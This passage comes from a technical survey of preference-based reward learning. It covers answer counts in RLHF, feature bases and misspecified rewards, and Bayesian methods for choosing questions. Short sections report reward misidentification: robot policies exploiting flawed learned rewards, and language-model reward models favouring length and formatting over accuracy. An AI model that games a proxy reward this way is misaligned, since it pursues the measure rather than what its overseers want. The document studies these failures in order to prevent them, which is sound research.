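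The search can save more answers when R_max is larger. With rewards spread over a range of 5, a star on the worst item has more than six times the variance of the neighbour chain. Reducing the standard deviation of the least certain difference to 0.1 takes about 186,000 answers per step with that star and about 28,000 with the chain. The saving of 158,000 is close to the upper estimate of the number of answers the search uses at λ = 1.0. The search would save more answers than it uses if the tolerance were tighter, but probably not if it were looser.

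The learner can also start with any star and ask each question a few dozen times. If the centre loses almost every comparison, the learner can switch to an item that beat it about 90% of the time and so has a reward roughly 2.2 higher. If rewards span a range of 5, the new centre is then near the middle, where a star does better than the neighbour chain. Kahle and colleagues propose this kind of screening experiment. It has no proof like the one for λ-SQE, but it needs hundreds of answers instead of tens of thousands.

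### Why a poor opponent makes learning exponentially slow

Suppose one option is worth 8 and another is worth 9, and a learner tries to find out which is better by asking a person to compare each with a reference worth 0. The person prefers the reference to the first option about 3.4 times in 10,000 and to the second about 1.2 times in 10,000. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of answers. If the learner asked the person to compare the two options directly, the person would choose the better one 73% of the time, and a few dozen answers would be enough.

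*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds that this problem weakens reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses comparisons to train language models. Many methods generate one response with the current model and the other with the original model. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, and the answers no longer show how to improve it further. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which turns errors in probability into errors in reward, can then reach the order of exp(R_max). All earlier guarantees for such methods grew exponentially with R_max, and some researchers had conjectured that this growth was unavoidable.

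Comparing intermediate options can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to estimate a large reward difference. Suppose two options differ in reward by 12. Using N answers to compare them directly gives a variance of about 163,000/N. If the learner can find options in between, splitting the same N answers equally among five comparisons with gaps of 2.4 gives a variance of 328/N. A gap of about 2.4, at which the better option wins 92% of the time, is the most efficient. With gaps of this size, the number of answers needed for a given variance grows with the square of the total difference instead of exponentially.

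Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, climbs in a similar way. Its subroutine, POPO, keeps one opponent policy fixed while it trains another:

1. It draws a prompt and generates one response with the current policy and one with the opponent.
2. A person says which response is better.
3. It refits the policy to all the answers so far, with a bonus for policies that the fitted model predicts will beat the opponent often.

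The bonus encourages the policy to try responses whose quality is still uncertain. Earlier methods based it on predicted reward, whereas POPO uses the predicted win rate, which the comparisons measure directly. After a set number of repetitions, SE-POPO makes the trained policy the new opponent and starts again. It does this about R_max times.

The proof rests on a link between win rates and rewards. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

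r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

Near the opponent's level, a policy that almost matches the best possible win rate is therefore also close to the best in reward. If y's reward exceeds that of y′ by more than 1, the inequality may fail, but the policy has made real progress and can serve as a stronger opponent.

For a simplified example, suppose the first opponent's response is worth 0 and the best is worth 9. A policy whose win rate is within 0.1 of the best possible wins about 90% of the time, so its response is worth at least 2.2. If each new policy becomes the next opponent, the same accuracy raises the value to about 4.4, then 6.5 and then 8.0. The learner never has to distinguish a win rate of 99.97% from one of 99.99%, as it would if it compared responses worth 8 and 9 against the first opponent.

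Chen and colleagues proved that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of d(R_max)⁷/ε² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, (R_max)⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, at which point a person would choose the worst response over the best less than once in a billion comparisons. The theorem therefore disproves the conjecture but doesn't show that the method reduces the number of answers needed at realistic values of R_max. The main proof also assumes that preference probabilities are weighted sums of the features, which fits awkwardly with the Bradley-Terry model, where rewards, not probabilities, are additive. An appendix extends the result to more general models.

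Chen and colleagues tested the opponent's role in practice by training an 8-billion-parameter language model with an existing method, using another model in place of human judges. In one version, both responses in each comparison came from the latest policy, while in the other, one came from the original model. After three rounds, the two versions beat the original model at similar rates, 91% and 89%, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. The paper's table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts both the text and the result reported elsewhere for the same method. If the text is right, the model trained against a weak opponent learned little more than how to beat that opponent.

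SE-POPO itself had a smaller advantage. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for the existing method and 73.0% for another method with a reward-based bonus. The tested version left out part of the bonus because that part was too slow to compute, and none of the experiments varied R_max.

SE-POPO looks for the best behaviour, so it can drop poor options without measuring them. A learner that must estimate every reward has to connect all the levels. The neighbour chain does this with few comparisons unless it has to cross a wide gap between two groups of items. Drago and colleagues' learner needs exponentially many comparisons to cross such a gap, because its two trajectories differ at only one step. Comparing trajectories that differ at more than one step can avoid this. Suppose the gap at step 1 is 8, and step 2 has a series of closely spaced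 rewards that also spans 8. The learner can measure the range at step 2 in small stages, then compare a trajectory that has the better item at step 1 and the worst at step 2 with one that has the worse item at step 1 and the best at step 2. The two returns are nearly equal, so the learner can estimate the wide gap about as precisely as a small one.

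## Choosing the features in which the reward is written

So far the learner has estimated a separate reward for every state-action pair at every step, so it learns nothing about the hallway from an answer about the kitchen. With a feature basis, it can use one answer to update its estimates of many rewards.

### From separate rewards to a few weights

A feature is a measurable property of a state-action pair, such as the distance to the nearest person or the energy used. With d features, written as a list φ(s, a), the linear model assumes

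r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a).

The learner knows the features and has to find the d weights in w. Adding up the features along a trajectory τ gives a vector Φ(τ), and the return is w · Φ(τ). In an MDP with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, using five features reduces the unknowns from 500 rewards to 5 weights. Drago and colleagues prove their counts for the opposite extreme, with one feature for every combination of state, action and step.

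The answer to a comparison depends on the weights only through the gap w · (Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)). The weights that make this gap zero form a hyperplane through the origin, and a noise-free answer shows which side of it the true weights lie on. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an exact preference probability would give the gap itself, so five comparisons with linearly independent feature differences would determine five weights, whereas the same MDP without features takes 490 comparisons.

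If features always rise and fall together, no comparison can determine their separate weights in the reward. For example, if every possible run that uses more energy also takes proportionally more time, the learner can't tell how much the reward penalizes each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity.

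### Fewer possible rankings

Without features, sorting 25 items (state-action pairs at one step) by reward takes at least 84 noise-free comparisons. Suppose instead that each item's reward is a weighted sum of two features. Each of the 300 pairs of items then gives one line through the origin in the plane of weights, and 300 different lines cut the plane into 600 wedges. All the weights within a wedge rank the items identically, so only 600 orders are possible.

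An active learner can find the right wedge with 10 questions. The first answer leaves half the plane, which contains 300 wedges, and a binary search through those takes nine more questions. A learner that picks pairs at random has to compare 213 of the 300 pairs for an even chance of being sure of the ranking, because its questions must include the two pairs that form the edges of the right wedge.

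The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of features:

| Features | Possible orders of 25 items | Fewest questions that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 10 |
| 3 | 85,102 | 17 |
| 4 | 7,590,600 | 23 |
| 24 or more | 1.6 × 10^25 | 84 |

These counts assume that the items' features are in general position, with no coincidences such as two pairs giving the same line.

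*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) analyses a closely related model, in which n items are known points in d-dimensional space and a person ranks them by distance from an ideal point that the learner doesn't know. Ranking by a weighted sum of features is the limiting case where the ideal point is very far away. For a fixed d, about n^(2d) rankings are possible, so any method needs on the order of 2d log₂ n comparisons.

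The algorithm adds the items in random order and asks for a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already determine its result. When k items are in place, the chance that a given comparison with the next item must be asked is of order d/k². There are k such comparisons, so adding the item requires about d/k questions on average. Summing over all n items gives a total of order d log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never asked more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

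That result is an average over all possible rankings, assuming each is equally likely. In the worst case, the saving can disappear. Jamieson and Nowak show that even in two dimensions, for some arrangements of the items, there is a ranking that takes at least n − 1 comparisons to confirm.

The trade-offs between steps in noise-free MDPs are another example. The earlier case with one state, two actions and 20 steps has only 20 relevant weights. These weights can produce fewer than 2^530 orders of the trajectories. If each answer halved the possibilities, 530 answers would be enough, but determining some orders takes at least 10,946 questions.

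The same condition limits generalised binary search, which chooses the question that splits the remaining candidate rewards most evenly. If every answer removes at least a fraction c of the remaining candidates, at most a fraction (1 − c)^n is left after n answers, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But when the last 10,946 wrong candidates each differ from the true reward on a different question, each answer removes only one. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes adapted the method to learn rewards by asking an expert for the right action in a chosen state. They prove exponentially fast convergence "under suitable conditions", but because their result is for expert actions, it does not give the number of comparisons needed.

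### Noisy answers: d/ε² or d²/ε²

Jamieson and Nowak also allow wrong answers. If each answer is wrong independently with probability at most p < 1/2, majority votes recover the whole ranking using on the order of d log²(n/δ)/(1 − 2p)² questions on average. This error model fits the Bradley-Terry model poorly, because near-ties push p towards 1/2 and the bound towards infinity.

For Bradley-Terry answers, a more useful result comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood and show that, after n answers, the typical error in the predicted gaps is at most of order

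√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

where γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward the model allows. An error of ε therefore takes order d/(γ²ε²) answers. Replacing 490 separate gaps with 5 features cuts the factor d by about 100.

"Typical" here means averaged over the questions the learner asked. Finding the weights is harder. If every question has a feature difference of length at most 1, its squared differences across the d directions sum to at most 1, so in at least one direction they average 1/d or less over the questions. An error in that direction can be √d times as large as the typical error in the gaps. To get the whole list of weights within ε, the learner therefore needs order d²/ε² answers, even if it spreads its questions evenly over all directions. This agrees with the d²/n squared error that Shah and colleagues proved for separate items. If the questions never vary the features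 in some direction, the learner can't find the weight in that direction, however many answers it gets.

A good fit to the questions also doesn't guarantee a good policy. For any number of answers, Zhu and colleagues can construct a problem where the policy that looks best under the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average. This can happen when the comparisons rarely include some action, because its estimated reward can be much too high. They therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. The loss then shrinks as √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. Their method uses data that has already been collected, but an active learner can also ask about the action that was rarely compared.

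### Two bases for the same rewards

Suppose a delivery robot's features are travel time x₁ and distance x₂, which are almost equal in suitable units: x₂ = x₁ + 0.1z, where z measures how fast the robot drove. A second basis uses x₁ and z. The two bases can express the same rewards, and maximum likelihood gives the same reward in both if there is no prior or penalty on the weights.

Now suppose the person cares only about speed, so the true reward is z. The weights are then 0 and 1 in the second basis, but −10 and 10 in the first, because z = 10(x₂ − x₁). Many methods start with a prior that each weight is probably small, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This prior counts about as much as 5 answers suggesting that speed doesn't matter in the second basis, and about 1,000 in the first. (These figures are for p(1 − p) = 0.2 and a difference in z between the two runs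 with variance 1.) A penalty on the sum of squared weights has the same effect.

The first basis also makes the calculation harder. If x₁ and z vary independently by similar amounts, the likelihood curves about 400 times more sharply in one direction than in another, and simple gradient descent can need roughly 400 times as many steps as in the second basis.

A well-chosen basis lets the learner use prior knowledge. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations by a person who attended to some features and neglected others. Following their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), they treat a feature as well taught if it varies little across the demonstrations and as neglected if it varies widely. A language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The prior then keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught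 features, is uninformative about the neglected ones and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. This works because each feature has its own meaning. If the basis mixed "distance to the person" with "distance to the apple", there would be no irrelevant weight to hold near zero.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects over a cluttered surface, this prior earned 13.0% more reward than the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3% more after 10. In a study with 12 people, the prior also improved the learned reward, as did telling participants which feature the robot was uncertain about. Participants were told what the robot should prioritize, and the learner was given the correct division of the features, so the study did not test the diagnosis.

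Telling people which feature to look at has a drawback. When only one feature was uncertain, simulated performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how much it mattered relative to the others.

### More features take more questions

Adding features makes it more likely that the model can represent the true reward, but doubling the number of features d doubles the d/ε² bound on the number of answers and quadruples the d²/ε² bound. A prior that keeps the weights of doubtful features near zero can avoid some of these extra answers. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, suppressing only the irrelevant features improved on the standard method, though by less than the full prior did.

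### When the basis omits something the person cares about

Suppose a robot can take one of four routes, and the person wants short routes that avoid a room where a baby sleeps. The true reward is 5 minus the length, minus another 3 if the route passes the room. The learner's only feature is length.

| Route | Length | Passes the room | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 3 |
| B | 2 | yes | 0 |
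| C | 1 | yes | 1 |
| D | 1 | no | 4 |

Routes A and B have identical features. The person prefers A 95% of the time, but the learner's model predicts 50% for every possible weight, so more answers would not change the prediction. If A and B are the only routes open, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess loses 3 units of reward.

Comparing A with C does more harm. The person picks A, the longer route, 88% of the time. The learner can explain this only by concluding that the person likes long routes. In another building, with no sleeping baby, the learner would therefore take the longer route.

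To bound the damage, let α be the approximation error: the largest error in any reward when the weights are the best available. (As before, the learner may add a constant at each step.) Here the best weight on length is −1. The best fit gives 1.5 to both long routes and 2.5 to both short ones, so every route is off by 1.5 and α = 1.5. If the learner's estimate differs from this best approximation by at most e, it differs from the true reward by at most α + e. The earlier argument for the limit 2He then gives

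loss ≤ 2H(α + e) = 2He + 2Hα.

More answers can reduce e but not 2Hα. The loss in the example can equal this limit. The best approximation gives C and D the same reward, so with H = 1 the robot may choose C and lose 3 = 2 × 1 × 1.5. If it made the same choice at each of 10 steps, it could lose 30.

### Why likelihood need not find the best approximation

Even the term 2He may not shrink to zero, because maximum likelihood looks for something else. It picks the weights whose predicted probabilities come closest, on average, to the answers for the questions the learner asked. When the model is wrong, different questions lead to different weights. In the route example, unlimited Bradley-Terry answers would give:

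| Questions | Fitted weight on length | Routes chosen | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C only | +2.00 | A or B | 1 or 4 |
| A against C and A against D, equally often | +0.30 | A or B | 1 or 4 |
| A against C once for every three of A against D | −0.31 | C or D | 3 or 0 |
| All six pairs, equally often | −0.58 | C or D | 3 or 0 |
| Best approximation | −1.00 | C or D | 3 or 0 |

With the first two sets of questions, the learner could choose B and lose 4, more than the best approximation could ever lose. An active learner controls the mix of questions but usually chooses them by a rule that assumes its features are complete.

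Such a rule also makes the learner less likely to collect evidence that a feature is missing. If A and B were equally attractive, A would win at least 19 of 20 comparisons in only about one in 50,000 sets of 20, so 20 answers would expose the problem. But every weight predicts 50% for this pair, so a learner that selects informative questions has no reason to choose it. The learner would have to reserve some questions for pairs with equal features.

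Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the general problem that methods that track uncertainty assume one of their hypotheses is right. Their robot learns from people who push its arm while it moves. It estimates how well its features can explain each push, and learns less from pushes that the features explain badly. In a user study, this reduced unintended learning.

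The safeguard is weaker when a known feature resembles the missing one. In a later paper by the same group, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people tried to teach a robot to stay away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for this but had one for the distance to a laptop. Where the two distances were correlated, it learned to stay away from the laptop.

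### Learned features can be the wrong ones

Designers can train a neural network on the comparisons instead of choosing features by hand. The network's last layer computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have learned. The reward is then no longer limited to what a fixed set of features can express, but the comparisons have to determine the features as well as the weights.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons and gave them all the information that the true reward depends on. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

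| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training runs. The network rewarded a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. Both distances shrink until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the signed distance keeps decreasing as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the robot learned to spin its arm. In both cases the policy reached situations that the comparisons had barely covered and where the learned reward was far too high.

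Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help on the feeding task, where the misleading input was one the reward depends on.

Leaving out a relevant input was even worse. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%, compared with 97% when the network could observe everything relevant. Observing the food was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

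In the scratching task, adding one hand-made feature that indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratch greatly improved performance, even though the network could in principle have computed it from its other inputs. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs had all failed to produce a working policy.

Reward models for language models have a similar problem. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, they often reward length and formatting instead of accuracy and relevance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes splitting the learned features into two groups, one sufficient to predict the reward and the other capturing irrelevant attributes such as length.

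### Asking for the reason as well as the answer

A person can also say why they prefer one behaviour. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons to guide which features a network learns. Their method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

1. A fixed language model turns the task description and the stated reason into two lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ(τ) of the same length, and the reward is φ(τ) · θ.
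2. The method splits φ(τ) into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it. This splits the reward into a portion connected with the reason and a remainder.
3. Training makes the first portion explain the person's choice under the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, pushes the remainder to be equal for the two trajectories. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the portion connected with the reason to differ by more than the remainder does.
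5. A further penalty stops the first portion from taking over the whole reward.

The first part equals (φ(τ) · ψ)(ψ · θ)/|ψ|². It is zero if the language model represents the reason and the task as unrelated, so the method relies on the language model to connect them.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, so within each task a network could predict every answer from colour alone. The test then swapped the colours. With two training tasks and 1,000 comparisons for each in the version without images, the networks predicted these shares of the test comparisons correctly:

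| Method | Pick, object states | Place, object states | Pick, images | Push, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Reason as an extra training signal | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63% | 81% | 43% | 93% |

The 17% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests the network relied on colour. Without step 4, average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 87% to 73%, so most of the gain came from keeping the remainder out of the explanation. The person wouldn't have to explain every answer, since ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78% on the picking task without images when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

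Transfer to a new task was weaker. After training on three manipulation tasks, ReCouPLe-EC predicted 66% of comparisons correctly on a fourth, compared with 55% when training used comparisons alone.

A program supplied all the answers and reasons. In the cube tests, the reason was always that the cube was larger, and this was always true. People may give a vague reason, or one that did not determine their choice, and step 3 would then train the network to base the preference on the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy and costly to collect.

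More varied comparisons can also reduce the confusion. When Hwang and colleagues trained the image-based networks on four tasks instead of two, accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap rose from 17% to 53% with comparisons alone, and from 71% to 96% with ReCouPLe-EC. An active learner that can construct its own questions could also present a large blue cube beside a small red one in the same task. One noise-free answer would then show whether size or colour mattered, if the learner already treats them as separate features.

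## Choosing each question from a belief about the reward

A learner can pick out a revealing question, like the one about the large blue cube and the small red one, only if it keeps track of which rewards are still plausible. Bayesian methods do this with a belief, which is a probability distribution over candidate rewards. They repeat four steps:

1. Score the available questions by how useful their answers are likely to be.
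2. Ask the person the question with the highest score.
3. Multiply the probability of each candidate reward by the chance of the person's answer under that reward.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

### Keeping a belief over a neural network

These steps are easy with a handful of candidates, but if the reward is a neural network with thousands of weights, the learner can't list every possible setting of them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this problem with a method called PreferenceEKF. It first trains the network on eight answers and extracts 200 directions from how the weights change during training. From then on, the weights can move only along those directions. The network they used for simulated walking has about 5,000 weights, so a full covariance matrix would have about 25 million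 entries, compared with 40,000 for 200 directions.

The belief is a normal distribution over positions along these directions. After each answer, PreferenceEKF updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the probability p that the person will prefer the first trajectory, compares it with the actual answer y (1 or 0), and moves the mean μ of the belief:

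μ_new = μ + K(y − p).

The gain K is large in directions that are still uncertain and that affect the predicted difference in return. It shrinks towards zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so a single surprising answer hardly changes a confident belief. This limits the effect of a mistaken answer, but it also slows the correction of a confident belief that is wrong.

When the learner only has to rank a few items, it can keep a belief about each item's score instead. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in education, where teachers compare pairs of essays to rank a whole class. Each essay corresponds to a trajectory, and its quality score to the return.

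### An informative question can be useless

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building through either the hall or the yard. The company also owns a second building, where the choice is between a lift and a ramp. The learner has three candidate rewards. The table shows how much more return each one gives to the hall than to the yard, and to the lift than to the ramp. The last two columns show the updated belief after two possible answers, each to a different question:

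| Candidate | Belief | Hall minus yard | Lift minus ramp | Belief if the person prefers the lift | Belief if the person prefers the yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| r2 | 0.40 | 2 | −4 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| r3 | 0.20 | −2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

For example, a person with reward r1 prefers the lift 98% of the time. If the person chooses the lift, the probability of r1 rises from 0.40 to 0.79, which is 0.40 times 0.98, divided by 0.50, the overall chance of that answer.

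The question about the lift and the ramp nearly settles whether r1 or r2 is true. But the robot goes through the hall whatever the person answers, because the hall has the higher return under both rewards and the probability of r3 stays at 0.20. The question about the hall and the yard can change the robot's route, because if the person prefers the yard, r3 becomes the most likely reward and the yard has the higher expected return.

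### Volume removal and mutual information

The oldest of the common scoring rules is volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues used in their 2017 driving simulation. It treats the belief as a volume. Step 3 of the loop shrinks this volume, and the rule picks the question for which even the less helpful answer removes a lot. If b(r) is the current probability of reward r, the score is the smaller of the two values, one for each answer, of

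1 − Σ_r b(r) P(answer | r).

With two possible answers, this score equals the probability of the less likely one. It is therefore at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

When answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, this rule can give the maximum score to a question whose answer reveals nothing about the reward. If the learner shows the same trajectory twice, the person chooses at random, so each answer has probability 1/2 under every reward.

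Mutual information corrects this by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person's own randomness:

I = H(answer) − Σ_r b(r) H(answer | r).

Here H is the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the true reward. If the question compares two copies of one trajectory, both terms are 1 bit, so the score is zero. With a continuous belief, the learner averages over a sample of rewards, and PreferenceEKF uses a sample of 100.

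*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis with applications from simulated driving to lower-body exoskeletons, covers both rules. Mutual information became the standard choice in robotics after it consistently outperformed volume removal. The question about the lift and the ramp still scores higher under mutual information than the one about the hall and the yard, because mutual information weights every distinction between rewards equally.

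### The value of an answer

The expected value of information measures how much an answer should improve the robot's next decision. If the robot can choose between actions a, the score is

Σ_answers P(answer) × max_a E[value of a | answer] − max_a E[value of a].

The first part is the expected return if the robot hears the answer and then acts. The second is the expected return if it acts straight away. The three rules score the example as follows, with the value of information calculated separately for each building:

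| Question | Volume removal | Mutual information | Value in the first building | Value in the second building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift or ramp | 0.50 | 0.70 bits | 0 | 1.54 |
| Hall or yard | 0.27 | 0.32 bits | 0.16 | 0 |
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

The more informative question is worthless while the robot works in the first building, but very valuable if it moves to the second.

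Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use this score to decide when and what to ask. Their robot interrupts the person only when the best available question scores above a fixed threshold. The formula in their paper puts the maximum inside the average over rewards, which would make every question's score exactly zero, but their description of the method matches the version above.

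The method was tested in a highway simulation with five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. One baseline asked questions at random times, and another asked whenever the value of the robot's best action was very uncertain. With simulated answers, the robot drove better and asked fewer questions on average with this method than with either baseline. In a study with people, participants also preferred the method's questions and driving. But to simplify the calculation, the method ignores the possibility of asking again later and scores each action as if the true reward will be known from the next step on.

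### Choosing what the belief should get right

A learner may need a reward for many decisions that it can't list in advance. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a function f(r, r′) that measures how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter. The learner then asks the question with the highest

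Σ_answers P(answer) × E[f(r, r′) | answer],

where r and r′ are two independent draws from the updated belief. The reasoning is that the true reward is unknown, but one draw can stand in for it while the other represents what the robot has learned. If all the plausible rewards agree under f, the learner has nothing left to ask, even if their weights differ.

Computing this directly would mean sampling from a new belief for every possible question and answer. Ellis and colleagues avoid that by rewriting the score as

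Σ_answers E[P(answer | r) P(answer | r′) f(r, r′)] / E[P(answer | r)],

with all the averages taken over the current belief. One set of samples is then enough to score every question.

In the robot example, let f be 1 if two rewards agree on whether the hall is better than the yard, and 0 otherwise. Two rewards drawn from the current belief agree with probability 0.68. Asking about the lift and the ramp does not change this probability, but asking about the hall and the yard raises it to 0.83 on average. Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of r.

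Ellis and colleagues tried three choices of f. The first checks whether each reward predicts the answers implied by the other. The second uses EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. The third compares how likely a person would be to choose each trajectory from a fixed set under the two rewards. The first and third can use trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if the person only answers questions about another setting.

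All three of their experiments involved such a transfer, and all used simulated answers, about 95% of which matched the true reward:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a simulation of feeding a patient, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and had to find the right spoon position for another.
- In a test with Reddit comments, it asked about writing quality in a forum on pets' health and had to judge comments in a forum on philosophy.

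The new rules learned faster than mutual information in all three tests, with improvements of up to 85%. The rule designed for a given measure usually did best on it, but in the Reddit test, the rule based on predicted answers eventually beat the rule based on choice probabilities on the measure the second rule was designed for. Ellis and colleagues suspect the cause was planning only one question ahead. Their baseline was mutual information, so the experiments don't show how random questions would have done.

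An earlier alternative, maximum regret, aims only to find the best trajectory. The learner looks for two plausible rewards for which acting on the wrong one would give a much worse trajectory, then asks the person to compare the best trajectory under each. This requires finding the best trajectory for any reward the learner considers, which can be slow or impossible.

### Why learners plan only one question ahead

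The best question to ask now depends on the questions the learner could ask later. With 25 items there are 300 possible pairs, each with two possible answers, so five questions can produce about 600⁵, or 8 × 10¹³, sequences of questions and answers. Finding the optimal plan is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. In practice, learners use greedy selection, asking whichever question looks best on its own.

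Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee if the score has two properties. Answers must never be expected to make the score worse, and the expected gain from a question must never increase as the learner collects other answers. The second property is called adaptive submodularity. When both hold, greedy selection achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the improvement that the best possible plan would achieve with the same number of questions. (Ellis and colleagues print this as 1 − 1/ε.)

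Mutual information lacks the second property. In the robot example, the question about the hall and the yard is worth 0.32 bits at first. If the person says they prefer the yard, the learner becomes less certain, and asking the same question again is worth 0.44 bits. Ellis and colleagues report that mutual information has no known guarantee in this setting and that the other common rules aren't adaptive submodular either. Their method has the guarantee only for choices of f that satisfy both conditions, and they don't show that any of their three choices does. The evidence for maximum regret and for Myers and colleagues' rule is also experimental.

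Sadigh and colleagues' early guarantee bounds the volume removed, which can be large even when the learner learns nothing. For example, a learner that keeps showing the same trajectory twice removes half the volume each time.

Jayasinghe and colleagues proved that, when ranking items, the belief eventually concentrates on the true scores if the person follows the Bradley-Terry model and the learner keeps asking about every pair at some minimum rate. Greedy rules may break the second condition. In a test with 15 items and 450 questions, a rule that always chose the most uncertain pair covered only 49% of the pairs. Choosing a fifth of the questions at random raised this to 72%, and a learner that keeps doing so will keep returning to every pair.

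The random questions didn't improve the rankings, and the purely greedy version was sometimes slightly better. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a connected set of comparisons is enough to determine every gap. The theorem also covers random questioning, so it doesn't imply that active selection is faster.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) comes closest to guaranteeing efficiency. Zhao and Jun argue that classical criteria such as D-optimality don't suit comparisons, and propose two algorithms. For the first, they prove a bound on the number of answers needed that depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case, and show that its main term is the best possible, up to a factor that depends on how large the reward gaps can be. The second is a simpler greedy method for practical use. In their tests on real and synthetic data, their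 approach needed fewer answers than existing methods.

### Asking several questions at once

Choosing questions one at a time is slow because the learner has to update its belief and search for a new question after every answer, while the person waits. Asking in batches reduces the waiting and lets several people answer in parallel, but the learner can't use early answers in a batch to choose later questions in it.

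The batch also has to avoid near-duplicates. Slight variations of a high-scoring question will score highly too, so the ten highest-scoring questions may be ten versions of the same one. Scoring every possible batch as a whole would solve this, but there are too many batches. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) calculates that 200 questions can form about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten. Checking them all at a million batches per second would take about 700 years.

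Biyik and colleagues therefore combine each question's mutual information with a measure of its similarity to the others. One of their simpler methods repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten are left. Another groups the questions into ten clusters and takes one from each.

Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. For a batch of two questions with mutual information q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the score is

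q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

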